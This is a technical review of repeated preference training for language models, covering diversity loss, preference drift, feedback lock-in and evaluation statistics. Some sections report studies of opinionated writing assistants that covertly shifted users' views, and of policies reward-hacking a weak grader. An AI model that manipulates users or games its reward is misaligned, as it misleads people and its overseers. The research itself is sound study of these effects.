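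Judges' taste for familiar text is another cause. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, call it typicality bias. They used HelpSteer, a public dataset that rates answers separately for correctness and for overall helpfulness, and took 6,874 pairs of answers with equal correctness. As a measure of how ordinary each answer was, they used its probability under a base model, which has only learned to predict text. They then fitted

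$$r(y) = r_{\text{true}}(y) + \alpha \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$$

and found $\alpha$ to be 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another, each give or take 0.07. People rated the more ordinary answer as more helpful. Putting this reward into the exact solution gives

$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{\,1+\alpha/\beta}\; e^{r_{\text{true}}(y)/\beta}$$

If three answers are equally good and $\alpha$ equals $\beta$, the exponent is 2. Probabilities of 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10 then become 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02, and the effective number of answers falls from 2.5 to 1.8.

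The size of this effect in real training is uncertain. The researchers estimated $\alpha$ from the average log-probability per token, but the formula uses the total for the whole answer. Putting the estimate of 0.57 directly into the formula, with $\beta$ at 0.05, gives an exponent of 12.4. If judges respond to the average instead, the exponent for 100-token answers is only 1.11. Equally correct answers may also differ in quality, since ordinary wording may be clearer. But even a weak bias can matter over repeated rounds. With a moving reference, each round adds 0.1 to the exponent, so it grows from 1.1 after the first round to 2 after the tenth.

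Reward models can have stylistic preferences that people lack. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) found that a set of superficial features had an average correlation of +0.36 with trained models' preferences and −0.12 with people's. *From Lists to Emojis* (2024) found that people, GPT-4 and open preference models were all biased towards particular formats. These biases were typically stronger in GPT-4, which also favoured emojis and hyperlinks when people did not. New comparisons by human judges can correct only the preferences that those judges do not share.

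Narrowing limits what later rounds can learn. In the three-answer example, two random samples from the SFT model differ 54% of the time. After ten rounds with a moving reference, they differ 4% of the time, and the remaining comparisons would be between two versions of the same answer. *PRISM* (2026) describes the same problem in reinforcement learning, where improvement stalls once the answers being scored are all variants of one solution. The gain guaranteed by Ferbach and colleagues' theorem also shrinks as the variance among the answers falls.

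### Measurements from a single pass through training

Karouzos and colleagues sampled sixteen answers per prompt on fifteen tasks from the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 models at each training stage. The table shows how much of the base model's embedding distance each stage removed or restored, in percentage points.

| | Fine-tuning on examples | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Kept at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
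| Think (reasons before answering) | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct (answers directly) | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| Reinforcement learning only | – | – | −7 | 93% |

The Think model's answers lost most of their variety before preference training began. Its fine-tuning examples came from only two other models, which the researchers think explains the steep drop. The Instruct model started from the fine-tuned Think model and was then trained on a broader set of sources, which restored a median of 40% of the lost variety. A narrowed model can therefore regain variety if its new data is varied enough. The models trained by reinforcement learning alone kept nearly all their variety, but they answered only 50% to 61% of school mathematics problems correctly, compared with 93% for Think.

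*Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites a study that instead found that fine-tuning preserved variety and DPO removed it. After DPO, 40% to 79% of TruthfulQA questions produced answers with only one meaning. The two findings are compatible if DPO narrows whatever variety remains after earlier stages. Karouzos and colleagues use this explanation for why DPO removed more variety from Instruct than from Think.

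These measurements cover one pass, with one stage of preference training, and much of Olmo 3's preference data came from models instead of human judges. So the results cannot show how much variety a second or third round of human comparisons would remove.

### Measurements over several rounds

The studies with repeated rounds mostly used mathematics, where an answer key replaces judges. In *Progress or Regress?*, Wu, Li and Liu (2024) trained three open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on their own answers to questions in mathematics, programming and common sense. Accuracy generally rose, then levelled off or slipped after four or five rounds, while the variety of solutions fell. With some methods, the models also got worse at problems unlike those they had trained on.

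*DIVE* (Qin, Liu and Liu, 2025) tracked the variety of a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model's solutions through six rounds of DPO. In each round, the model answered the same training questions, the researchers paired correct solutions with incorrect ones, and the policy from the start of the round served as the reference. Variety fell steadily. Accuracy on school mathematics rose by 10 to 12 points and peaked between the fourth and sixth rounds. But the chance of solving a problem at least once in fifty attempts hardly changed, so the training mostly raised the probability of solutions the model could already find.

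Narrowing was milder on a more specialised task. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) used up to six rounds of DPO to train a model to describe in words what another model's internal activations represent. The gains were large in the first few rounds and then shrank. The model continued to give different descriptions for different inputs, probably because a stock description would have failed the task. However, the text within each description became more repetitive, so the researchers used validation performance to choose which round's model to keep.

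These experiments show that repeated preference training can narrow the range of a model's answers. None of them collected new human comparisons in each round, so they don't show how fast this narrowing happens when people judge open-ended answers.

### Similarity between different models

Answers can also lack variety across models. Karouzos and colleagues cite a 2025 report by Jiang and colleagues that aligned models from many families and of many sizes gave very similar answers to open-ended prompts. A user who switches assistants may therefore get similar answers. The similarity could come from shared tastes among judges or from training models on one another's output, as when Olmo 3 was trained on output from two other developers' models.

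Wei, Zhang and Zhang (2026) analyse the second possibility in *Stability and Diversity of Networked Self-Consuming Generative Ecosystems*. In their theory, each model trains repeatedly on its own real data and on the other models' latest output. Suppose, for example, that two models each learn the average length of an answer, from real data averaging 100 and 200 words. If half of each model's data comes from the other, they settle at 133 and 167 words, which preserves a third of the original difference. The researchers prove a limit on how different the models can stay and show that the models settle if the share of synthetic data is small enough. Their tests used artificial data points and small images, without human feedback.

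### Remedies and what they cost

Mixing reference data into every round limits narrowing, as Ferbach and colleagues showed in their analysis of curation, but it also limits improvement. In the three-answer example, it kept the best answer at 14% or below.

Another remedy is to alternate between conflicting preferences. In *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse* (2026), Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues extend the theory of curation to two reward functions. For each item of training data, the model writes several candidates, and one of the two functions, chosen at random, is used to select the winner. If the functions favour clearly different answers, the model settles on a mixture of both, roughly in proportion to how often each function is used.

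The protection depends on how strongly the preferences differ and how evenly the draw divides between them. Suppose two groups of users have exactly opposite preferences between two answers, and each person chooses from many samples. The update rule then gives the smaller group's favourite the following share in the long run.

| Smaller group | Preference of 1 point | Preference of 3 points |
|---|---|---|
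| 10% | 0% | 6% |
| 20% | 0% | 17% |
| 30% | 7% | 28% |
| 40% | 28% | 39% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |

With a one-point preference, any group smaller than 27% loses its answer entirely, because the rule treats an honest minority just like the malicious users in the previous section. To keep a minority's answers, a developer has to give that group more than a proportional weight.

In an image experiment of 25 rounds, two equally weighted preferences left 3.0 effective classes of image, and five left 5.4. A 30/70 split left 1.0, no better than a single preference. Falahati and colleagues also ran 30 rounds on a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, with separate reward models for helpfulness and safety. Alternating between the two kept both helpfulness and safety competitive, while training on either alone made the other worse. Alternating also left about 60% of two-word sequences in the output distinct,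 compared with 47% to 49% under a single reward. However, this measures only variety in wording, and a measure of this kind rose for Olmo 3 while its stories converged in meaning.

Developers can also add variety to the objective. An entropy bonus with weight $h$, alongside the KL penalty, changes the exact solution to

$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{\,\beta/(\beta+h)}\; e^{r(y)/(\beta+h)}$$

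The exponent on the reference is now below 1, so training raises rare answers relative to common ones of equal quality. *Building Coding Agents via Entropy-Enhanced Multi-Turn Preference Optimization* (2025) uses such a term for this reason, noting that standard DPO preserves the ratio between equally correct answers and so cannot undo earlier narrowing. When the reference is updated each round, the policy approaches a distribution proportional to $e^{r(y)/h}$ over many rounds instead of collapsing onto the best answer. With $h$ at 1, the probabilities in the three-answer example settle at 0.09, 0.24 and 0.67, or 2.3 effective answers.

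The drawback is that worse answers also remain, and the SFT model's influence eventually disappears. Nonsensical strings vastly outnumber sensible ones, so the reward model has to score all the nonsense very low.

Changing the direction of the KL penalty involves a similar trade-off. The usual penalty averages over the policy's answers, so dropping an answer that the reference model gives 10% of the time adds only 0.11 nats. The forward version averages over the reference model's answers, so the same omission makes the penalty infinite. *Diverse Preference Optimization* (2025) cites experiments with DPO in which the usual direction gave the best accuracy and the least variety, while the forward direction gave the most variety but somewhat lower accuracy. The paper's own method keeps the usual penalty and chooses training pairs for both quality and variety.

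Qin and colleagues also changed how pairs are chosen. They pooled solutions from all rounds, discarded extreme outliers, and repeatedly added whichever remaining solution made the selected set most varied. With fifty samples per question, this raised the embedding distance among correct solutions by 43% on school mathematics and 20% on competition problems. First-attempt accuracy was slightly higher on both, but the chance of solving a competition problem within fifty attempts was lower, at 58.6% compared with 60.6% for the plain method.

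A user can recover some variety without retraining the model. When Zhang and colleagues asked models for five answers together with their probabilities, the creative writing was 1.6 to 2.1 times as varied as when they asked for one answer at a time. Much of the benefit may come from asking for a list. On a four-point scale, people rated the variety of jokes at 1.83 for single requests, 2.93 for plain lists and 3.01 for lists with probabilities. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) also found that asking for probabilities worked about as well as, or worse than, simply asking for all the answers. Lists can lower the quality of each answer, especially with smaller models. A developer could use lists to produce more varied pairs of answers for the next round of feedback, but these studies did not test that.

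### Separating wanted narrowing from loss

Training is meant to narrow the model's answers to some extent. If the SFT model sometimes gives the wrong temperature for baking bread, training should remove that answer, and any measure of variety will fall when it does.

When a program can check answers, a developer can measure variety among all answers and among only the correct ones. Suppose the embedding distance between answers falls from 0.30 to 0.12 overall and from 0.20 to 0.10 among correct answers. The second fall is 56% of the first, so slightly more than half of the narrowing affected correct answers. Karouzos and colleagues calculated this share for Olmo 3's Think model. It was 83% for following format instructions, 57% to 64% for mathematics, 38% on one programming test and less than 10% on another. The correct programs were still more alike in structure than the base model's, so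 the text measure probably missed some of the loss of variety in code.

Narrowing among correct answers also makes majority voting less useful. Taking the most common of sixteen answers raised the base model's accuracy on school mathematics by 24 points but Think's by only 0.4, although Think had much less room to improve. On TruthfulQA, majority voting made every model less accurate, because the most common answer was often the misconception that the question was designed to test.

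Open-ended prompts have no answer key, so people have to judge the answers that have disappeared. A developer can sample answers from the SFT model or an early policy, find the kinds that the latest policy no longer gives, and ask judges whether each would be acceptable to someone who wanted it. Asking only which answer is better would reintroduce typicality bias and hide the minority's preference. The judges also need to hold different views, particularly on contested questions, where embedding distance can show that answers have become more alike but not which viewpoint is missing.

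## When people's preferences change with the model

Repeated rounds of feedback can converge only if the judges' preferences stay fixed, as the theorems and simulations above assume. Real judges' preferences may have changed by the tenth round, perhaps partly because of the model they have been judging.

### Why judges' choices change

Habit is one reason people's preferences change with the model. Someone who has read bulleted answers for a year may come to find plain paragraphs hard to skim and start choosing them less often.

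Better answers also change what people choose, sometimes without changing their preferences. Once both answers are correct, judges choose on tone, though they care about correctness as much as before. But a good answer can also change a judge's preferences by teaching them something. A person who has only seen lists of possible reasons why their bread failed may be content with such a list until another answer explains how to check whether the dough has risen.

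The judges may also be different people from one round to the next. Suppose 70% of one group and 40% of another prefer short answers. If the first group's share of the judging falls from 80% to 20%, the short answer's win rate falls from 64% to 46%, so the majority preference reverses even though nobody has changed their mind.

Developers also revise the instructions they give to paid judges. If a developer starts telling judges to reject answers with dead links, earlier comparisons in which judges preferred answers with invented links become wrong by the developer's new standard.

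A change in preferences from any of these causes can be legitimate. By the test of endorsement, a change of mind is legitimate if the person would stand by it after checking the facts and learning what caused it. The judge who learned about rising dough would pass this test, but a judge who has come to trust a confident tone probably would not. A change that comes from habit may pass or fail. When the instructions or judges are new, the developer has to ask whether the new rule or group better represents the people who will use the model.

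Even when people's preferences change for legitimate reasons, it is still an open question which preferences should count. *Right Now, Wrong Then* (Son, Bankes and colleagues, 2024) cites work by Carroll and colleagues that sets out several possible goals when preferences drift. One is to satisfy the preferences people started with, and another is to prioritize those they hold at a particular time, such as the present.

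### A model in which preferences follow the output

Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, extend the theory of curation from fixed preferences to preferences that the model influences. They describe each answer $x$ by a list of features $\varphi(x)$ and people's tastes by a matching list of weights $w$. An answer's score is the inner product of the two, so it is highest when the answer's features match current tastes. Each round starts with curation as before: a person picks one of $K$ answers, and the next model learns from a mixture in which picked answers make up a share $s$ and reference data the rest. Here a factor $\tau$ multiplies the scores, and a larger $\tau$ makes people's choices more predictable. The new step comes after retraining, when people's tastes move a fraction $\lambda$ of the way towards the average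 features of the new model's output:

$$w_{t+1} = (1-\lambda)\,w_t + \lambda\,\bar\varphi(p_{t+1})$$

Suppose a model can give a short or a long answer about dense bread, with features (1, 0) and (0, 1) respectively. It gives the short answer 80% of the time, but people's weights are 0.4 for short and 0.6 for long. If $K$ and $\tau$ are both 2, $\lambda$ is one-half, and there is no reference data, the long answer wins 60% of the comparisons between the two.

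In the first round, both samples are short 64% of the time. They differ 32% of the time, and the short one wins 40% of those comparisons. The next model therefore gives the short answer 77% of the time (64% + 13%). The long answer has gained because people prefer it. But their preference for the short answer then moves halfway from 40% to the model's new rate of 77%, reaching 58%. In the second round, the short answer wins 58% of mixed comparisons, and its share returns to 80%. After tastes shift again, it wins 68% of mixed comparisons, and its share rises to 86%.

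| Share of short answers (%) | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drifting tastes, picked answers only | 80 | 77 | 80 | 86 | 100 |
| Same, from an even start | 50 | 45 | 41 | 38 | 1 |
| Fixed tastes, picked answers only | 80 | 77 | 73 | 69 | 37 |
| Drifting tastes, half reference data | 80 | 63 | 57 | 55 | 51 |

If people's tastes drift with the model, the answer it gives more often at first wins out, whereas with fixed tastes the long answer would eventually take over from either start. By the tenth round people really do prefer the answers they get, so a developer who surveyed them then would find nothing wrong.

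The last row assumes reference data that is half short and half long. In this example, the process reaches the same outcome wherever it starts if picked answers make up at most two-thirds of the data. If they make up 80%, it has two stable outcomes, with short answers making up either 83% or 17% of the output.

### How much the theorems guarantee

Wei and colleagues prove that without reference data, every answer has its own equilibrium, in which the model gives only that answer and people's preferences match it exactly. If the process starts close enough to one of these equilibria, it converges to it. For answers with unrelated features, starting close enough requires at least that one answer already makes up more than seven-eighths of the output. They also say, more loosely, that any item people even slightly prefer eventually dominates. The first row of the table is a counterexample, because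 people preferred the long answer at the start and it disappeared.

With reference data, the theorem guarantees a single equilibrium when

$$s\,(L_p + 2L_w) < 1, \qquad L_p = 2e^{2\tau}(2+e^{2\tau}), \quad L_w = 2\tau e^{4\tau}$$

For $\tau = 2$, this limits picked answers to about one in 30,000, although the example behaves well up to a share of two-thirds. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that these constants describe the worst case.

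The model also assumes that everyone shares the same tastes and that these only move towards what people see. Someone who grows tired of short answers and starts to want long ones would push the process the other way.

### Tests on images and news text

The main experiment used CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes. In each of twenty rounds, the model generated 10,000 images, a program simulating users selected 5,000, and the researchers trained the model further on the result. When the simulated users initially preferred aeroplanes, aeroplanes rose from about 10% of the output to more than 95%. Cats came to dominate instead when the users initially preferred them. When 90% of the training images in every round were real, the classes stayed close to even, whichever class the users initially preferred.

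The researchers repeated the test on a 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2, using news items on four topics. After ten rounds that began with a preference for sport, more than 90% of its output was about sport. Reference data again reduced the concentration, but the topic proportions fluctuated from round to round, and GPT-2 produced some topics more than others even when it trained only on a balanced mix of real news.

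These experiments are weak evidence about changing preferences, because tastes moved only 1% of the way towards the output in each round. After twenty rounds, at least 82% of the original taste remained, so fixed preferences would have produced nearly the same takeover. When the researchers raised the rate to 30%, aeroplanes took over more slowly, because tastes first moved towards a mixture that still contained every class. The tests used $\tau = 5$, for which the theorem would allow only about one picked image in ten billion. The runs with 10% picked images therefore agree with the theorem's conclusion but don't meet its condition.

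Wei and colleagues also show how to choose reference data that protects rare content. They wanted each of four image classes to stay above 8% of the output. An even mix of real images failed to achieve this when it made up half of the training data, but succeeded at 80%. A mix weighted towards the four classes succeeded when it made up only 33% of the training data, and cost about a third less than the even mix at 80%.

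### When models train on each other's curated outputs

A model can also absorb the preferences of another model's users. Zhang, Wei and Zhang (2026), in *When and How Human Curation Backfires*, analyse two models that retrain on real data and on curated outputs, some of which come from the other model. When preferences are fixed, more curation improves the score of a single model, but it can lower a model's score when there are two.

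The simplest reason is that some of the added data reflects the conflicting preferences of the other model's users. Curation can also backfire when it initially pushes the model in the right direction. Suppose that in every round, curation makes model A's answers 1 point clearer but 1 point less detailed. Model B rewrites A's answers, and A trains on the rewrites too. For each point of detail missing from A's answers, the rewrites lack half a point of detail and lose 0.8 points of clarity. Compared with no curation, A's clarity is 1 point higher after the first round, 0.2 higher after the second, and 0.2 lower after the third. It eventually settles 0.6 points lower.

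The paper's own numerical example also ends with a lower score. However, some deviations from its stable point grow by a factor of 1.64 with each exchange, so repeated training would never reach that point. The clarity example does converge, so the negative effect does not depend on this flaw.

In an experiment on CIFAR-10, researchers trained two image generators, one with simulated curators who preferred warm colours and the other with simulated curators who preferred cool ones. Half of each model's training data was real. The researchers then added 2,000 curated images to the warm model's 8,000 training images. Adding these images raised the warm model's score when no more than 30% of its synthetic data came from the cool model. In one setting where the cool model supplied a larger share, adding them lowered the warm model's score and raised the cool model's.

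The effect was smaller in the language experiment. Two half-billion-parameter Qwen models, one for summarising long articles and one for paraphrasing short texts, trained entirely on each other's data, and their scores on their own tasks hardly changed. The curation did no real harm, but it was wasted because each model learned to handle inputs that its own test did not contain.

### Evidence that assistants change what people think

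All of these simulations specify in advance how preferences behave. Experiments with people test whether a model's output can change them.

In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 Americans to write a post on whether social media is good for society. A third wrote alone, and the others received suggestions from GPT-3, which had hidden instructions to argue either that it is or that it isn't. Participants with the favourable assistant were about twice as likely to argue that social media is good as those who wrote alone, and the critical assistant had a similar effect in the other direction.

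In a survey after the task, 45% of the people with the favourable assistant said that social media is good for society, compared with 35% of the control group. On the full answer scale, this is a shift of 0.22 standard deviations, enough to move an average person from the 50th percentile to about the 59th. The critical assistant produced a shift of 0.19 standard deviations. Few people noticed the slant, and even when the assistant contradicted their views, only 30% found its suggestions unbalanced.

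The researchers deliberately gave the assistant a strong slant, so an ordinary assistant might have a smaller effect. Participants also took the survey within minutes of arguing a case, which might have made them more likely to report agreeing with it. The experiment shows that opinions can shift, but it does not show whether the shift lasts.

*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*, a later study led by Sterling Williams-Ceci and Mor Naaman, found that people's attitudes moved towards the assistant's position in two preregistered experiments with 2,582 people. The topics included the death penalty and voting rights for felons, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. Digital Watch's *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes* reports that the suggestions had a stronger effect than ready-made arguments, and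 that warning people about the bias, before or after they wrote, did not prevent the shift. These shifts are suspect by the test of endorsement, because people did not choose the influence and could not correct for it.

People also defer to a model on simple judgements. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, participants decided whether a set of twelve faces looked more sad or more happy, saw a biased AI's answer, and could then change their own. They changed it in 32.7% of the trials where the AI disagreed and 0.3% of those where it agreed. They did so with the AI's answer on screen, and such deference may end when the AI is gone. Researchers have to remove the AI and test people again to detect a lasting effect, as *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* did with a simulated medical image task.

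Wei and colleagues also cite a 2024 study by Doshi and Hauser, which found that generative AI made individual writers more creative but made their work as a group less varied. If the next model learns from such texts, even newly written human data will carry some of the previous model's style.

These experiments support only one half of the loop, the model's influence on people, and only over a single session. None of them retrained a model on feedback from the people it had influenced.

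### The lock-in hypothesis

Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) propose in *The Lock-in Hypothesis* that the full feedback loop between people and a model can lock a whole population into a false belief. In their mathematical model, users repeatedly measure an unknown quantity with random error and combine their measurements with an AI's estimate. The AI bases its estimate largely on what users believe, but users treat it as independent evidence. They therefore count their own evidence twice, and the AI learns from their overconfident beliefs.

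Suppose 100 users each hold one unit of evidence. The AI gives each user's belief a weight of 0.11, so its estimate carries 11 units. Each user then gives that estimate a weight of 0.11, which adds 1.21 units to the user's original unit. Because the added evidence exceeds the original, confidence in the early estimates grows faster than new measurements can correct them. With weights of 0.09, the first round adds only 0.81 units, and the effect fades over later rounds. In general, beliefs lock in when the number of users multiplied by the two weights exceeds 1.

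Even millions of users may not be enough to exceed this threshold, because the weights may shrink as the number of users grows. Qiu and colleagues note that a poll of millions may sway a person less than a talk with a few friends. They also note that fact-checking, and abilities the AI gains without human data, would weaken the feedback loop. The theorem shows only that beliefs do not reach the exact truth. It does not give the size of the error, which could be small if the early measurements were good.

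The researchers then simulated the loop with 100 copies of GPT-4.1-Nano as users and another copy as an authority that summarised their opinions. On all four topics, taken from a Reddit debating forum, opinions ended near one extreme, at around 0.1 or 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1. But the researchers told the simulated users how much to trust the authority and gave them no new evidence. The users were also all copies of the same model, whose leanings could have moved their opinions in the same direction.

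Qiu and colleagues looked for evidence from real use in WildChat, a year-long record of 837,989 conversations between 167,062 users and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They measured how varied the ideas in users' messages were, focusing on morality, politics and religion. Over the year, ideas on these subjects became less varied in GPT-4 conversations but more varied in GPT-3.5 conversations.

They also checked whether the trend bent downwards when the site switched to a newer version of a model. On their main measure, it did at all three switches they could test, though other measures gave less consistent results. In a further analysis, they followed the most active 1% of users and controlled for each person's identity. All six measures of variety fell after updates, but only two of the falls were statistically significant, and the fall in the main measure was not ($p = 0.07$).

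The researchers call this evidence preliminary and say they do not know why the drops occurred. Something else may have changed around the same dates. The measure also records only what people write to a chatbot about, and people can ask about fewer subjects without changing any belief.

### What to do with old comparisons

If preferences change, old comparisons go out of date. Son and colleagues modify DPO by multiplying the loss on each comparison by

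$$\gamma^{\,T-t-1}$$

where $t$ is the time people made the comparison, $T$ is the present, and $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1. With one batch per time step and $\gamma$ at 0.5, the newest batch has full weight, the one before it half, and the one before that a quarter. As $\gamma$ approaches 1, the method becomes ordinary DPO.

The researchers report that this method clearly outperformed ordinary DPO when preferences drifted, and matched it when they did not. They created the drift artificially, in some tests by labelling the older comparisons with one reward model and the newer ones with another.

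Discounting older comparisons conflicts with Wolf and colleagues' finding that pooling all rounds at full weight works best. But they used a fixed gold reward model to label comparisons, so old comparisons were as valid as new ones. Whether discounting or full weighting works better depends on how fast preferences change and how many comparisons each round provides.

Suppose a developer has four rounds of comparisons between the same two answers and wants to estimate the current gap between their scores. With 100 comparisons a round, one round's estimate has a random error of about 0.2. If the true gap moves by 0.1 each round, the average of all four rounds lags behind the current gap by 0.15. The table gives the typical total error of three methods.

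| | Newest round only | All rounds equally | Weight halved each round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 comparisons a round, no drift | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| 100 comparisons a round, drift of 0.1 | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.14 |
| 10,000 comparisons a round, drift of 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.15 | 0.07 |

Pooling data from all rounds works best when preferences are stable. When preferences drift, it is better to discount older rounds if data is scarce and to use only the newest round if data is plentiful. CharacterFlywheel's records give some support for pooling when the judges are human, since reward models trained on later batches still predicted earlier choices well.

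A developer can measure drift by asking current judges to compare a sample of old pairs again. If two judges working at the same time agree on 72% of pairs, as Stiennon and colleagues' labelers did, then about 72% agreement with the old choices shows no sign of drift. On 400 pairs, a fall to 60% would be far too large to be due to chance. Asking people who have never used the model to judge the same pairs would help show whether the model caused the change.

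A single discount rate discounts a comparison about whether bread needs to rise as quickly as one about bullet points, even though the first stays valid for longer. When the instructions change, the developer can do better by relabelling or removing only the comparisons that the change affects.

Discounting older comparisons is meant to help the policy keep up with changing preferences, but it can also strengthen the model's influence on those preferences. If people have come to like short answers because the model writes them, the newest comparisons reflect that influence, and only the oldest show what people wanted before. Discounting the oldest comparisons moves the policy towards the new taste sooner, and in Wei and colleagues' model, the policy's output then shifts people's tastes further in the same direction.

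## Testing whether a round helped and deciding on another

Before paying for another round, a developer needs to know whether the last one produced a better model. The tests go in this order:

1. Pick one saved version of the new model, using prompts set aside for that choice.
2. Have people compare it with the previous model and with a fixed baseline, such as the SFT model, on prompts that neither training nor the choice has used.
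3. Run both models on tasks that the comparisons did not cover.
4. Check whether the policy has started to exploit errors in its reward model.

### How many comparisons a test needs

Suppose people would choose the new model's answer 52% of the time. With $n$ independent comparisons, the measured win rate has a standard error of about $0.5/\sqrt{n}$. At the usual 5% level, the developer claims a difference only if the result is at least 1.96 standard errors from 50%. For the test to succeed 80% of the time, the true win rate has to lie a further 0.84 standard errors out, or 2.80 in total. If $\delta$ is the distance from 50%, this requires

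$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2}{4\delta^2} = \frac{7.84}{4 \times 0.02^2} = 4{,}900$$

Detecting a true win rate of 60% takes 196 comparisons, 55% takes 784, and 51% takes 19,600. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (Lee, 2026) uses the same formula with a 90% chance of detecting the difference, which raises the figure for 52% to about 6,600. These numbers exclude ties, so if judges call 30% of pairs a tie, the developer needs 7,000 pairs to get 4,900 decisions.

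Gains between rounds can be small. CharacterFlywheel's versions before launch won only 50.2% to 52.5% of their comparisons with the previous version. If a new version's true win rate is 52%, a test with 500 comparisons would detect the gain about one time in seven. Lee argues that human tests are often inconclusive because they collect too few judgements, rather than because the models are equally good. To show a plateau, a developer has to rule out any gain worth having. An even split over 4,900 comparisons would rule out a 52% win rate, because the 95% interval runs from 48.6% to 51.4%.

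It is safer to plan the full test around the smallest gain that would justify a round, decided in advance, than around a gap estimated from a pilot. Lee recommends planning from a pilot of 30 to 100 judgements, but this works only for large gaps. In the paper's own example, a pilot of 50 gives a win rate of 56%, with a 95% interval from 42% to 70%.

The formula also assumes that the judgements are independent. If each judge makes $m$ comparisons and the correlation between one judge's choices is $\rho$, the developer needs $1+(m-1)\rho$ times as many comparisons. With 100 comparisons per judge and a correlation of 0.01, the requirement nearly doubles. Lee found that correlation within prompts added almost nothing to the requirement on the public site Chatbot Arena, but did not check for correlation within judges, and results may differ for a small paid team.

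Adding more judges cannot remove the random variation between training runs. *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* (2026) reports scores averaged over three training runs for each method, and even these averages did not rise steadily. One method's score on Arena-Hard fell from 52.4 to 50.8 in the third round. Another method's two AlpacaEval scores fell in the second round and recovered in the third. A developer who wants to know whether the procedure still works, and not just whether one model is better, should repeat the training with different random seeds.

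### Why wins over each predecessor may not add up

Comparing each new model with a fixed baseline shows whether the gains accumulate, and it can do so with few comparisons. If each of five successive models beats its predecessor 52% of the time, the Bradley-Terry formula implies that the fifth beats the original about 60% of the time. Detecting a 60% win rate takes about 200 comparisons.

Real judges may not follow the formula. *Preference learning made easy* (2025) points out that the formula requires more than a consistent ranking. If A beats B 60% of the time and B beats C 70% of the time, A has to beat C 77.8% of the time. In the earlier example with three groups of judges, the formula predicts that three successive wins of 67% would give the final policy an 89% win rate against the starting policy, but the policy had returned to its starting point and could only tie. A more common cause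 of such mismatches is a change of judges or prompts between tests, so that each model wins by a slightly different standard.

Some training methods guarantee only that each new policy improves on the previous one. In *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences*, Tsai, Nanda and colleagues (2026) studied Direct Nash Optimization, an iterative method related to DPO. They note that its theory guarantees only this improvement, and only for an exact version that nobody can run on a language model.

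*Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found that GPT-4-Turbo's rankings of models were highly sensitive to the choice of baseline. Inconsistencies grew as the models came closer in quality, as models from successive rounds usually do, although outright cycles between models were rare. Adding a second baseline from another developer gives some protection. A baseline also becomes less informative as models improve. Once a model beats it 95% of the time, a successor that beats that model 52% of the time raises the figure by less than 0.4 points. The developer should then add a stronger baseline and run both for one round to connect the old results to the new ones.

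### Judges, prompts and tasks kept out of training

The reward model used to train a policy is a poor way to evaluate it. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared two AI graders that checked answers against written criteria during training. The weaker grader agreed with a separate panel of graders 76% to 82% of the time, and the stronger one agreed 92% of the time. With the weaker grader, the training reward rose sharply, while the panel's scores improved much less and levelled off. The model trained with the weaker grader peaked at step 200 on HealthBench, a medical benchmark created independently of the grader and the panel, and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The model trained with the stronger grader was still improving at the end.

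Switching to a related model as judge may not be enough to remove bias. In the main runs by Tsai and colleagues, GPT-4o wrote reference answers, rated the training pairs and judged the final test. They cite research showing that an AI judge favours models trained on its own output, with an average bias score of about 24%. In that research, a bias of about 3% to 9% remained when the judge and the model that produced the training data were different but belonged to the same family.

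If humans judge the results, the developer should use people who did not supply the training comparisons. It should also set aside whole conversations for testing, because splitting the comparisons at random would put parts of the same conversation in both the training and test sets.

For tasks the feedback didn't cover, both models should answer the same questions. Suppose that on 1,000 questions, only the old model is right on 60 and only the new one on 40. The new model scores two points lower, with a standard error of one point, half what it would be if the two models' mistakes were unrelated. But if a developer runs 20 independent benchmarks at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%. Testing each at the 0.25% level lowers this to about 5%. The benchmarks should cover known faults as well as skills, and should include the measures of variety described earlier. OpenAI's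 have covered sycophancy since its 2025 update.

### How picking the best version inflates the gain

Suppose the developer saves ten versions during training and tests each on its own 500 comparisons with the previous model. If all ten are only as good as the previous model, each has a true win rate of 50%. The standard error is 2.2 points, and the highest of ten such results is on average 1.54 standard errors above the mean, so the best version appears to win 53.4% of the time. If this happened in five successive rounds without any real improvement, multiplying the odds would still suggest that the last model beats the first two-thirds of the time.

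If the versions do differ in quality, part of the top scorer's lead is real. When their true scores have a standard deviation of one point, the top scorer of ten appears to lead the average by 3.8 points, of which only 0.6 is real. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), which analyses companies that submit many variants to a public ranking and keep the best, treats the whole lead as bias, but a developer who deploys the winning version keeps the real part.

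Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, measured how much picking the top scorer inflates its score on public benchmarks. They ranked models on half the tasks and rescored them on the other half, and the top model's score was off by an average of 2.38 points. They then estimated the inflation by repeatedly resampling the tasks and ranking the models again, and correcting for it reduced the error to 0.73 points. The error in a single round of training may be smaller, because a developer has far fewer saved versions to choose from than a leaderboard has entrants, and because halving the tasks added noise to these results.

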